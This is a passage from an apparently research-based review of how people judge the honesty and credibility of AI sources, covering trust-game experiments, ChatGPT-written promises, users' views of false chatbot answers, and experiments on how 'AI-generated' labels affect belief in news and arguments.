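The human speakers scored clearly higher than both the robots and the smart speakers on trustworthiness and goodwill, the qualities related to honesty. On competence, they scored only about a third of a point higher than the robots on a seven-point scale, and not significantly higher than the smart speakers.

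This contradicts the idea that people trust machines more because machines have no agenda. Participants did see the machines as less aware of other people's wishes, thoughts and feelings, giving the robots an average of 2.3 out of 7 and the smart speakers 2.4, compared with 3.9 for the humans. But participants who attributed more awareness to a device rated it slightly higher on all three qualities, whether its information was correct or false. Those who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic did not find the devices' information more credible either.

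A low score for goodwill need not mean that participants suspected the smart speaker of bad intentions. They rated whether it "has my interests at heart," using a questionnaire developed for human speakers. Someone who thinks a smart speaker can't care about people will rate it low, but may still believe its information about student grants. The sample was also young, with a high proportion of women and students.

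Whether the information was correct made no significant difference to how participants rated any of the speakers, even though a separate group had rated the correct text 44 points more credible than the false one on a scale of about 100 points. Finkel and Krämer suggest that participants gave little weight to the information because it had no consequences for them. The experiment therefore shows how people rated each kind of speaker, but very little about how they would treat a machine they had caught in an error.

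### Acting on a machine's message

In a sender–receiver game, the sender knows something the receiver does not and sends a message about it that may be false. The receiver then makes a choice that determines how much money both of them earn, which gives the receiver a reason to care whether the message is true.

*Truth-Telling in a Sender–Receiver Game* (Zhang, Moisan and colleagues, 2022) had receivers choose between two cards. The safe card always gives the receiver 20 points. The risky card gives the receiver either 36 points or 4, with equal chances, and only the sender knows which. The sender earns the most, 30 points, when the receiver takes the safe card. A sender who sees that the risky card is worth 36 therefore has a reason to say it is worth 4.

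Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier games between people in which 78% and 66% of receivers followed the sender's recommendation. In their first experiment, 95 pairs of people played 60 rounds each. Receivers took the risky card more often when the sender said it was worth 36. But they followed this message less readily when the sender would lose 30 points by telling the truth than when the sender would lose only 10, so they seem to have considered the sender's motive.

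In the second experiment, 119 receivers knew they were playing against computer algorithms, but not how honest each algorithm was. Each receiver played 60 rounds with each of three algorithms. When the risky card was worth 36, the three algorithms lied 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. When it was worth 4, all three lied 10% of the time. Receivers again took the risky card more often after hearing that it was worth 36.

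It would be easy to read this as a presumption that algorithms are honest, but the lie rates suggest a simpler explanation. Because the two values of the card are equally likely, the share of "36" messages that are true is:

P(worth 36 | message "36") = (1 − L) / (1 − L + 0.1)

L is how often the algorithm lies when the card is worth 36. The share of "4" messages that are true is 0.9 / (0.9 + L). These shares determine the average number of points the receiver gets from the risky card after each message.

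| How often the algorithm lies about a 36-point card | "36" messages that are true | Average points from the risky card after "36" | "4" messages that are true | Average points from the risky card after "4" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 32 | 82% | 10 |
| 50% | 83% | 31 | 64% | 15 |
| 80% | 67% | 25 | 53% | 19 |

The safe card gives 20 points, so a receiver would earn the most by following every message, even from the algorithm that lied most. The receivers' choices fit these figures well. After a "36" message, which was worth following whichever algorithm sent it, they treated the three algorithms about the same. After a "4" message, they avoided the risky card more with the most honest algorithm than with the least honest one, whose "4" messages were true only slightly more than half the time. They could have learned to respond this way from the results of earlier rounds, without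 presuming anything about algorithms in general.

The two experiments do not give a clean comparison of people and algorithms either, because the human senders and the algorithms lied at different rates. Still, receivers who had been more generous in a separate test took the safe card, which benefits the sender, more often than less generous receivers did when the sender was a person, but not when it was an algorithm. Receivers seem to have used the algorithms' messages without caring much about the algorithms' earnings.

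People also respond to experience in games that depend on a partner's cooperation. *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless* presented partners in a 50-round trust game as either human or AI, and made some more trustworthy than others. Human players adjusted their investments based on their partner's behavior.

### Promises that ChatGPT wrote

Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, studied promises that a person makes but an AI may have written. Their main experiment had 1,082 participants recruited in Britain. Player A could end the game at once, giving both players £1.25, or leave the decision to player B. Player B could then take £3.50 and leave A with nothing, or accept £2.50 and roll a die that gave A £3 five times out of six. If A received nothing, A could not tell whether B had been selfish or A had been unlucky with the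 die.

One group could not communicate. In another, B could write A a message. In a third, B could either write a message or choose one of five ChatGPT-written promises to roll the die. Both players in this group knew about the ready-made promises and knew that people in an earlier test had often failed to recognize them as AI-written.

| What B could send | A trusted B with the decision | B chose to roll |
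|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 46% |
| A message of B's own | 56% | 66% |
| A message of B's own or a ChatGPT promise | 51% | 76% |

A players trusted 57% of the promises that ChatGPT had written, compared with 62% of the promises in the group without ChatGPT. B players kept 78% of the ChatGPT promises and 79% of those in the other group, so the AI-written promises were about as reliable. When ChatGPT was available, A players trusted 58% of the promises that B players had written themselves, though there were only about 20 of these. The possibility that an AI had written a promise may have been enough to make it less convincing.

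The lower trust in ChatGPT's promises is weak evidence, however, because a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance with 100 promises in one group and about 130 in the other. A players who received a promise also estimated, on average, that fewer B players would roll when ChatGPT was available (57%) than when it was not (63%), but this difference just missed statistical significance.

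B, a person, would decide whether to keep the promise, so even a clear difference would not mean that A players thought ChatGPT dishonest. Bogliacino and colleagues had expected a promise from a machine to seem less sincere. A players may also learn little about B from a promise that takes one click to send. In the ChatGPT group, only 9 of the 32 A players who received no message trusted B, which fits this explanation. Perhaps they wondered why B had not made even that small effort.

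### How users understand ChatGPT's false answers

People who use ChatGPT for research or schoolwork sometimes receive false answers. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, asked 220 users in Britain and the United States about such answers and interviewed 12 of them at greater length. They use "banal deception" to mean false or misleading output from a system that does not intend to deceive. Users can still form false beliefs, because a fluent conversation gives them little reason to stop and think.

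The survey asked users which kinds of deceptive answer they had encountered. The most common were oversimplified answers (54%), outdated information (47%) and factual inaccuracies (40%). Fewer users reported misleading implications (27%) or fabricated stories (16%). In everyday language, the three most common kinds are errors, not lies, so most users seem to have had mistakes in mind.

The survey cannot show how many users would describe a false answer as deception in their own words, because Zhan and colleagues wrote the list of categories themselves and recruited only people who said they had received deceptive answers. Even in this group, 41% said they rarely received such answers, and only 7% said they received them very often.

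About 50% of the users held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for misleading output, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible, and 10% held users responsible. In Kneer's study, the robot received as much blame as a person, but Kneer asked only how much blame Ken deserved and did not offer participants a manufacturer to blame. When people can choose, many seem to blame someone other than the machine.

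A user may blame the designers for carelessness, though, as one blames a carmaker for faulty brakes, without thinking that they wanted to mislead anyone. The question about responsibility did not separate blame for carelessness from blame for dishonesty. The users' behavior suggests that most did not feel seriously betrayed. After a deceptive answer, 54% continued to use ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

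In the interviews, conducted in early 2024, some users said they trusted ChatGPT less after they noticed inaccuracies, while others had started with little trust and gained more as they discovered how useful it was. Users generally became more cautious after false answers. Apparently, they could come to value the tool more and still check its answers.

### Trust in AI compared with trust in people

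Whether people trust AI more or less than they trust other people depends on which people AI is compared with. In *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) asked 289 people in China and 288 in the United States to rate how trustworthy they found various people, AI with a physical body (such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a drone), and AI that was only software (such as a chatbot).

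Chinese and American participants both trusted AI less than family and close friends but more than strangers. Chinese participants also trusted AI, whether it had a body or was just software, more than ordinary friends and relatives they did not know well. Americans trusted AI with a body slightly more than these friends and relatives, and trusted AI software about as much as them.

The comparison with strangers matters for source labels because readers often know nothing about the human author of a text. But participants gave only one overall rating for each kind of AI, which could reflect different kinds of trust. Someone who calls a robot vacuum cleaner trustworthy probably means that it cleans the floor without breaking anything, while a stranger may seem untrustworthy because they could steal. Higher ratings for AI than for strangers would therefore be weak evidence that an AI label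 makes people more likely to believe a written statement.

Zhang, Jing and Gu found that Chinese participants who had more experience of being deceived, or had felt the effects of deception more strongly, trusted AI software somewhat less. They found no such link among Americans. The questions were about deception in general, so the Chinese participants may have applied a caution learned from people to software.

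Survey results also appear to conflict on whether trust in AI replaces trust in people or accompanies it. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* compares 38 countries and finds that people trust AI more in countries where they trust one another less (a correlation of about −0.35). Yet within both countries that Zhang, Jing and Gu studied, individuals who trusted other people more also trusted AI more. Both results can be true, because countries differ in many ways besides trust, such as wealth and how the media portray AI, and a pattern among countries need not hold among the people who live in them.

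People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries who received ethical advice from a human or an AI. They generally trusted the human advisors more, but still tended to move their moral judgments towards the AI's advice. A low trust rating is therefore a poor predictor of whether people will reject what an AI tells them.

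### Direct judgments of truth

The most direct test would be to give people true and false statements from an AI and from a person, and ask whether each speaker was telling the truth. Bond and DePaulo combined hundreds of studies of human speakers, but there seem to be few comparable tests with AI speakers.

*Deception detection in educational AI* (Salem and Sumi, 2024) came close to such a test but had no human speaker for comparison. At a middle school in Japan, 22 pupils aged 14 and 15 listened to ten short talks by Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Eight of the talks were deceptive. In one, the robot claimed that Suriname was cold and that its people ate penguins for dinner. In others, it tried to sell a miraculous sugarcane juice or win votes. After every talk except a motivational speech, the pupils said whether the robot was telling the truth and whether they believed it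 completely, answering yes or no to each.

Most pupils thought the robot was telling the truth, and all were surprised to learn afterwards that it had deceived them. Half the pupils saw a human face on the robot and half saw an anime face. Those who saw the human face were more likely to say they believed the robot completely. This fits Finkel and Krämer's finding that people found a device somewhat more credible when they saw more of a mind in it. However, Salem and Sumi found no significant difference between the faces in how human the robot seemed overall.

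The pupils may have believed the robot mainly because it spoke to them in a lesson at school. They might have believed a human teacher just as much, or more. Only one of the nine talks they judged was truthful, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well pupils could tell true talks from false ones. A pupil who said the robot was telling the truth could have meant that it was sincere, that its facts were right, or both.

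On the present evidence, people do not generally presume that an AI is honest or accurate. They rate machines below people on honesty and goodwill, probably in part because they think machines have little capacity for either. They rate machines closer to people on competence, but most Germans in the 2023 survey rejected the claim that language-generating AI is always correct. People still often act on what a machine tells them. One explanation, from truth-default theory, is that a person can accept a statement without first deciding whether its source is honest or likely to be right.

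## What an AI label does to belief in the same text

Researchers can measure the effect of an AI label directly, without relying on what people say they expect of machines, by randomly assigning source labels to the same text. They usually ask readers how accurate or credible the text is. Any drop in these ratings under the AI label is called the AI penalty. In the largest experiments with news, the penalty is about 2% to 4% of the rating scale. Other careful experiments found no clear penalty.

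### Choices that affect the result

Researchers can compare an AI label with a human-author label or with no label. Readers of unlabeled text guess who wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed some Americans an unlabeled message about a public policy. Of these readers, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. If almost a third of the comparison group already thinks an AI wrote the text, an AI label can change fewer readers' beliefs about who wrote it. Unlabeled text is still the more useful comparison for judging a law that requires labels only on AI content, because human writing would remain unlabeled.

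Readers can rate either a text or its author. In *The impact of authorship and AI attitude*, 219 people were told that an author was human or an AI, rated the author's competence, and then read a text that was the same for everyone. They rated the human authors as more competent, but this rating measured an expectation because they had not yet read the text.

An AI label can lower readers' opinion of the author more than their opinion of the text, but it can also do the reverse. In *The Effects of Assumed AI vs. Human Authorship*, 734 people read the same GPT-written science news article, labeled as written by either an AI or a human. The AI label lowered the article's credibility by 0.36 standard deviations and its source's credibility by 0.24. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one reader's rating and the average.) These effects are large compared with most others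 in this research.

The real author matters too. When the same text is shown under both labels, one label is false, and readers may notice that the style does not suit it. They may also prefer human or AI writing whatever the label says. A study that uses only human-written or only AI-written texts cannot show whether the penalty depends on who wrote them.

### Headlines with an AI label

*News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues, 2022), published a few months before the release of ChatGPT, reported two experiments with 4,034 Americans. Readers rated headlines, all written by people, as less accurate when the label named an AI reporter. They might instead have seen an AI without human desires or emotions as more accurate, since trust in the news media was falling.

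The most detailed evidence comes from *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), which reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in total. In the first, run between August 31 and September 4, 2023, almost 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines laid out as Facebook posts, with no news outlet named. Half of the stories were true and came from mainstream outlets, and half were false and came from fact-checking websites. Each story had two headlines, the original and one ChatGPT wrote from the full article. Every participant saw eight human-written headlines and eight AI-written ones.

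Altay and Gilardi divided the participants into five groups, which differed only in the labels they saw:

- no labels
- an AI label on all eight AI-written headlines
- an AI label on four of the eight AI-written headlines
- an AI label on four AI-written headlines and, wrongly, on four human-written ones
- a "false" label on all eight false headlines, and no AI labels.

Half of the participants rated how accurate each headline was, from 1 ("certainly false") to 6 ("certainly true"), and the other half rated how likely they would be to share it. The AI label lowered ratings whether the story was true or false and whether an AI or a person had written the headline. Across both kinds of rating, it lowered the score by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for the "false" label, so readers did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false."

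When all the AI-written headlines carried the label, their accuracy ratings fell by 0.21 points on the six-point scale. Willingness to share them fell less, and that fall could have been due to chance. Most people were unlikely to share any of the headlines, so the label could not have reduced sharing by much.

An average drop of 0.21 points could mean that every reader became slightly less sure, or that about one reader in ten dropped two whole points while the others ignored the label. In the second case, the label would be what truth-default theory calls a trigger for a few people and have no effect on most. The averages are consistent with both explanations. Still, 62% of participants expected the label to affect them, saying it would make headlines seem less true.

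The second experiment tested why the label causes doubt. On March 20 and 21, 2024, about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain each rated how accurate ten headlines were and how willing they would be to share them. One group saw no labels. The other four saw a label on every AI-written headline, and three of these groups first read an explanation of what "AI-generated" meant.

| What participants read about the label | Ratings of AI-written headlines, compared with no label |
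|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.10 points lower |
| A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved the clarity and style | No significant difference |
| A journalist chose the topic, and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | No significant difference |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | 0.08 points lower |

Readers given no explanation of the label responded much like those told that AI had done everything. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people assume full automation unless told otherwise. Participants' answers support this. When asked what an AI label usually means, those who had read no definition agreed most strongly that AI wrote the whole article (5.11 out of 7) and least that AI chose the topic (3.29). The idea of AI doing all the writing therefore probably mattered more than the idea of AI picking the subject. The assumption of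 full automation was wrong in this experiment, because ChatGPT had written only a headline and a one-sentence introduction from an existing article.

This interpretation is plausible, but it depends on differences of about a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Among Americans alone, only the explanation that AI had tidied up a journalist's text led to significantly higher ratings than no explanation. The two reassuring explanations both gave AI a smaller role, but they also both mentioned a journalist, so readers may have been responding to the presence of someone who could catch mistakes. The same may be true of the joint human and AI fact-checks that Zhang, Fang and Pan tested.

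Altay and Gilardi found a penalty similar in size to the one in earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, wrongly labeling human-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 2.11 percentage points. They report that the AI label in the earlier experiments lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 points when each reader saw only one kind of label, and by 3.63 points when each reader saw both. Seeing both labels probably draws attention to the difference between them, so an experiment that shows both may find a larger penalty than a reader would apply to a single post.

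### A news article for the British public

Most of these experiments use online panels of volunteers, who may know more about AI than other people do. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a panel recruited from randomly chosen British addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The others saw no label.

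The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range between the lowest and highest answers. By the same measure, the accuracy penalty was 4.2% in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment and 2.4% in their second. Their own percentages are lower because they seem to have divided by the number of answers on the scale, which is one more than the range. The British readers saw the label only at the end of the article, so it probably changed their opinion of text they had already read.

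Readers who saw the label were also less interested in learning more about basic income. But they supported the policy as much as the other readers did and were no more worried about misinformation online. The label had the same effect whether the article argued for basic income or gave both sides.

Half of the participants first read a short text saying that AI can produce human-like writing and that its use in news articles is increasing. The penalty was smaller in this group, although Wang and colleagues had expected the reminder to increase it. The reminder may have made AI-written news seem normal, or it may have made people suspect that the unlabeled article was also AI-written. Either would narrow the gap between the labeled and unlabeled versions. Of those who read the reminder, 53% said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI in recent months, or were not sure.

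### Arguments that persuade under either label

Gallegos and colleagues ran their experiment at almost the same time, on July 1 and 2, 2024, and found no significant penalty. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message in favor of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes or importing medicines. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told participants that the author was "an expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or told them nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

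On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points. The increase was 1.04 points smaller under the AI label than under the human label, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the increase by only 0.11 points. The labels did not significantly change ratings of the messages' accuracy either.

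In the published version of the paper, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) report that 92% of participants who saw a label believed it. When the researchers excluded those who did not, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance.

These results conflict less with the headline experiments than they seem to. Gallegos and colleagues chose a sample large enough to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference in support, but the penalties for headlines and articles are about that size or smaller. Each person rated the accuracy of only one message, while Altay and Gilardi got a more precise estimate by having each participant rate 10 or 16 headlines. The labels may also have affected readers differently, because "an expert AI model" suggests more competence than "AI-generated". The messages also cited evidence and experts, so readers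 had something to judge besides the author.

The two experiments from the summer of 2024 had similar results for persuasion, though. British readers thought the labeled article was less accurate but did not support basic income any less, and American readers became more supportive of the policy whichever label they saw. Readers can apparently rate a text as less accurate and still be influenced by its argument. The 12-country study of moral advisors found a similar gap between trust and influence.

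The label may have more influence in a longer exchange. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, published in 2026, participants discussed a conspiracy belief with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, and others thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, confidence in the belief fell about 14 points more among people who thought they were talking to a human and about 8 points more among those who knew it was an AI. The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases but wrote its replies during each conversation, so participants did not all read the same text. The comparison also left out 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human.

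The AI in that experiment still changed minds, but less than the supposed human did. The difference seems to disappear across a wider range of situations. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI was as persuasive as humans overall. They counted perceptions, attitudes, intentions and behavior together as persuasion, so their average is weak evidence about belief in a particular statement.

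In *Equally Credible?*, Ptaszek and Metzger (2026) asked participants directly about the credibility of news articles or social media posts labeled as written by an AI or a human. Participants found AI-labeled and human-labeled texts mostly equally credible, although posts seemed slightly more credible with a human label. They used about the same number and kinds of clues to judge both. People with unfavorable attitudes towards AI did not rate AI-labeled texts lower, which would be surprising if the penalty came from a general dislike of the technology. These results make a large penalty unlikely for texts of this kind, but they do not rule out one of 2% to 4%.

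### When the label and the real author pull in opposite directions

Readers can prefer text written by an AI and still dislike the label "AI-generated." Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed this with answers to health questions, such as how to treat burns. Some answers came from health professionals and others from a version of GPT-4 released in January 2024. The researchers labeled each answer as coming from a professional or from AI, regardless of who had written it, and did not warn participants that the labels could be wrong.

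Each of the 142 participants read six answers, three under each label, and rated them on a 13-item questionnaire about trust. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Real author | Labeled as human | Labeled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

The AI label lowered trust by 0.25 points when a professional had written the answer and by 0.20 when GPT-4 had. Across both authors, trust averaged 4.04 with the human label and 3.82 with the AI label. The real author had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, as GPT-4's answers averaged 3.97 and the professionals' averaged 3.89. People most trusted the answers that GPT-4 had written but that were labeled as a professional's.

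Readers trusted GPT-4's text slightly more than the professionals', but if every label had been correct, the professionals would have scored higher, 4.01 to 3.87. Someone who looked only at those two scores might wrongly conclude that GPT-4 wrote less trustworthy answers.

The label effect is the more reliable of the two results, because the same people rated answers under both labels. The other result, a gap of 0.08 points, compares two groups of about 70 people who read either the professionals' answers or GPT-4's, so it could partly reflect who was in each group. About nine in ten survey participants were aged 18 to 34. A second experiment, with 40 people in a laboratory, supported the survey results, and participants' eye movements differed between the labels.

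Participants' written comments suggest why the label mattered. One participant trusted professionals more because they had learned facts in school, while an AI had learned from online sources that were not all factual. Another thought an AI could draw on more research than any one person. Both comments are about whether the answer is likely to be correct, not whether anyone wants to mislead the reader. A third participant said the AI label made them read more critically, as a trigger would. Others said they ignored the label and checked the information in other ways.

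In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, ChatGPT's wording and the AI label also had opposite effects. Participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the original headlines for the same stories. The AI label lowered accuracy ratings for AI-written headlines by 0.21 points, which almost canceled that advantage. A news site that switched to AI-written headlines and labeled them as such might see no change in how accurate readers found its headlines, even though the label was lowering the ratings.

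### How a small penalty and many null results can both be right

Three reviews cover the experiments on news. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 30 experiments. Readers found news slightly less credible when they thought a machine had written it, but machine authorship made no difference on average to their broader evaluations of the news.

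In a 2026 meta-analysis of 31 studies, Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 estimates of the source label's effect. They found that labeling news as AI-generated slightly reduced the perceived credibility of both the message and its source, and that both effects were statistically significant.

Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence*," reviewed 47 studies and seem at first to contradict this. They did not calculate an average, because the studies differed too much in what they showed people and what they measured. Instead, they counted how many studies pointed in each direction:

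| Outcome | AI lower | No difference | Mixed or dependent on conditions | AI higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility (28 studies) | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Trust (15 studies) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Only 5 of the 28 credibility studies found a clear penalty, but that is partly to be expected if the true penalty is small and most of the studies had few participants.

Suppose that an AI label always lowers credibility by 0.15 standard deviations. In the bell-curve model of judgment, that would reduce the share of readers who believe a true statement from 80% to about 75%. The typical study in the review had about 336 participants, or 168 for each label. The standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the measured gap between two such groups, is then:

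√(2 / 168) ≈ 0.11 standard deviations

To be statistically significant, the measured gap has to be about twice the standard error, or 0.21. That is more than the true penalty of 0.15, so a study would find a significant penalty only if chance exaggerated it. This would happen in about 28% of studies. The other 72% would report no significant difference, even though the label had the same effect in all of them.

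A meta-analysis of 30 such studies would include about 10,000 people. The standard error would shrink to 0.11 / √30, or 0.02, and a penalty of 0.15 would be unmistakable. A single study would need about 1,400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that penalty. The studies by Altay and Gilardi and by Wang and colleagues were both larger than that, and both found a penalty.

The effect of an AI byline must vary, and in some situations the byline probably helps. Small samples cannot explain the six studies in which readers found AI news more credible, because if the penalty were always 0.15, fewer than one study in 1,000 would find a significant result in the opposite direction. Licenji and Hoxha found such results mainly for routine reporting, where readers may see automation as objective or efficient. This matches what people say about tasks they think suit a machine. On politically divisive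 subjects, readers tended to interpret the AI byline according to their existing loyalties, and Wang and Huang found a more negative effect on evaluations of news about social and political topics than about the environment.

The reviews also cover somewhat different questions. Some of the studies in Licenji and Hoxha's review compared an AI's text with a different text by a journalist. If readers prefer the AI's writing, that can hide the effect of the label, as it nearly did with Altay and Gilardi's headlines. Only ten of the 47 studies dealt with explicit notices about the use of AI, and only five of those gave a usable result for credibility. Two found no effect, two had mixed results and one found a positive effect. The positive result came from an experiment on help with fact-checking, where the notice told readers about a useful service as well as the use of AI.

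Licenji and Hoxha warn against reading their counts as evidence that labels generally have no effect. A count gives a study of 100 people the same weight as one of 2,000, and a "mixed" result may include a penalty for some topics or readers. The meta-analysis by Kim and colleagues is the better guide to the average effect of a label on the same news text. The counts are more useful for showing that this average does not apply everywhere.

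The findings on trust are more one-sided than those on credibility, since no study found that readers trusted AI-written news more. Licenji and Hoxha suggest that people may accept the facts in an article but still object to a machine doing a journalist's work, because they want someone to be responsible for it. Such readers would rate the newsroom lower without doubting any particular sentence, so low trust in AI journalism does not always mean that people think its reports are false.

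The reviews disagree about whether the penalty depends on who actually wrote the text. Kim and colleagues found a larger penalty when a human had written the article, while Wang and Huang found a more negative effect on news evaluations when a machine had written it. These findings are not direct opposites, because evaluations can include more than credibility, such as quality or readability. In the experiments that tested both labels on both human and AI text, the penalty was similar whoever wrote the text. In the health survey, it was 0.25 points for human text and 0.20 for AI text, and Altay and Gilardi found no difference between human-written and AI-written headlines. The label seems to matter more than any mismatch between the label and the writing.

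### Whether the penalty has changed as AI has improved

If readers mark down AI text because they expect errors, the penalty should shrink as AI systems become more accurate and people notice. The table lists the main experiments in chronological order and, where possible, gives each effect as a share of the full range of the answer scale.

| Experiment | Date | What readers rated | AI label compared with | Effect of the AI label |
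|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues | Published June 2022 | Accuracy of headlines | Human label | 1.9 or 3.63 percentage points lower |
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | August–September 2023 | Accuracy of headlines | No label | 4.2% lower |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | March 2024 | Accuracy of headlines | No label | 2.4% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | Mid-2024 | Accuracy of an article | No label | 4.1% lower |
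| Gallegos and colleagues | July 2024 | Accuracy of a policy message | Human label and no label | No significant difference |
| Sun and colleagues | 2024 or 2025 | Trust in health answers | Human label | 5.5% lower |
| Ptaszek and Metzger | Published 2026 | Credibility of articles and posts | Human label | Mostly none |

These results do not show a steady decline. The best comparison over time is between Altay and Gilardi's two experiments, in which the penalty fell from 4.2% to 2.4% in about seven months. But the confidence intervals (1.6% to 6.6% and 0.8% to 4.0%) overlap considerably. For the second experiment, Altay and Gilardi also added British participants, dropped six outdated headlines and asked everyone about both sharing and accuracy. A few months later, the penalty in the British sample was 4.1%, though for a different kind of text.

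The 2026 result might mean that readers have become used to AI, but Ptaszek and Metzger used different texts and questions from those in earlier studies. Earlier research had also found equal ratings. Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, combined 12 studies with 4,473 participants and found no difference in credibility between automated and human-written news. Those studies date from a time when news software mostly turned data into simple reports. In a 2014 experiment by van der Kaa and Krahmer, Dutch journalists preferred articles with a human label, but other Dutch readers tended to prefer those with a computer label.

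Readers' opinions of AI writing have changed more clearly. In the studies that Graefe and Bohlken reviewed, people found human-written news much more readable than automated news. By 2023, American readers rated ChatGPT's unlabeled headlines as more accurate than the originals, and participants in the health survey later trusted GPT-4's answers slightly more than professionals'. Better writing seems to have made AI text more believable, but labeling it as AI still seems to make people believe it less.

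The experiments with known dates that found a penalty were run in 2023 and 2024, when far fewer people used AI regularly and its answers were less reliable. Only 7% of people in Britain used ChatGPT every week in mid-2024, according to a survey that Wang and colleagues cite. Readers with so little experience had to judge the label mostly by what they had heard about AI. Altay and Gilardi expect the penalty to grow if people come to associate AI mainly with misleading content, and to weaken if they get used to seeing it in ordinary, accurate work. If they are right, better AI would reduce the penalty only as far as readers noticed the improvement and connected it with the label.

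## Whether a label makes people better at catching false statements

An AI label lowers ratings of news text by about 2% to 4% of the scale, but that average does not show which statements lose credibility. The same average drop would help readers if the label made them doubt only false statements, and harm them if it made them doubt only true ones.

The table shows these two patterns, along with equal doubt of everything, for the reader in the earlier worked example.

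| Effect of the AI label | True statements believed | False statements believed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same as human label) | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| More doubt of everything | 71% | 38% | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| More doubt of false statements only | 80% | 38% | 1.14 | −0.27 |
| More doubt of true statements only | 71% | 50% | 0.54 | −0.27 |

As before, if a label increases readers' doubt about true and false statements equally, only the criterion rises. If it increases their doubt about only one kind, the criterion rises to −0.27 whichever kind it is, so a researcher cannot tell a helpful label from a harmful one without also measuring discrimination, which rises when readers doubt only false statements more and falls when they doubt only true ones more.

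When readers give ratings instead of true-or-false answers, the gap between the average ratings of true and false items can roughly measure discrimination, and the average rating of all items can roughly measure the criterion. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of both true and false headlines, which fits the pattern of equal doubt. Other experiments have produced quite different results.

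### Flawed arguments under five labels

In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels affect how well people notice logical fallacies, errors in reasoning that can make a weak argument persuasive. One example is treating a claim as true because most people believe it. Readers can spot a fallacy without knowing anything about the subject, so differences in knowledge should matter less than they do with factual claims.

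In January 2026, 505 people in the United States read a short introduction to fallacies and then 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. Participants rated the reasoning in each comment from 1 ("not at all logically accurate") to 5 ("completely logically accurate"). Each participant saw either one source label on every comment or no labels. Whatever the label, people had written all the comments with AI assistance. Each news story appeared with a sound comment for some participants and a flawed one for others, so the choice of stories cannot explain the results.

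| Label | Sound comments | Flawed comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Participants rated sound comments about the same under every label, but they rated flawed comments much higher when they thought a human had written them, alone or with AI assistance. Compared with the human label, the AI label seems to have helped by making people doubt only the flawed comments.

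People who saw no label were at least as good at separating flawed comments from sound ones as people who saw the AI label. The two groups' ratings of flawed comments differed by 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. The human label therefore made people less critical, rather than the AI label making them more critical.

Averaged over all comments, ratings were 3.56 under the human label and 3.17 under the AI label, a difference of about 10% of the scale's range. Without the unlabeled group and the separate results for flawed comments, this difference would have looked like ordinary evidence of an AI penalty. The average without a label was 3.14, almost the same as with the AI label.

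Reading times support the idea that the human label lowered scrutiny. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put the human first spent about 25 minutes on the comments, while the others spent about 28, a difference of about six seconds per comment. The faster readers were just as confident in their ratings as the other participants who saw a label.

Leniency does not seem to explain the effect of the human label, though people may not have wanted to be harsh to a person. Leniency should also have raised the ratings of sound comments, which had plenty of room to rise on the five-point scale. But participants shown the human label gave sound comments the lowest average rating of any group, though the difference was not significant.

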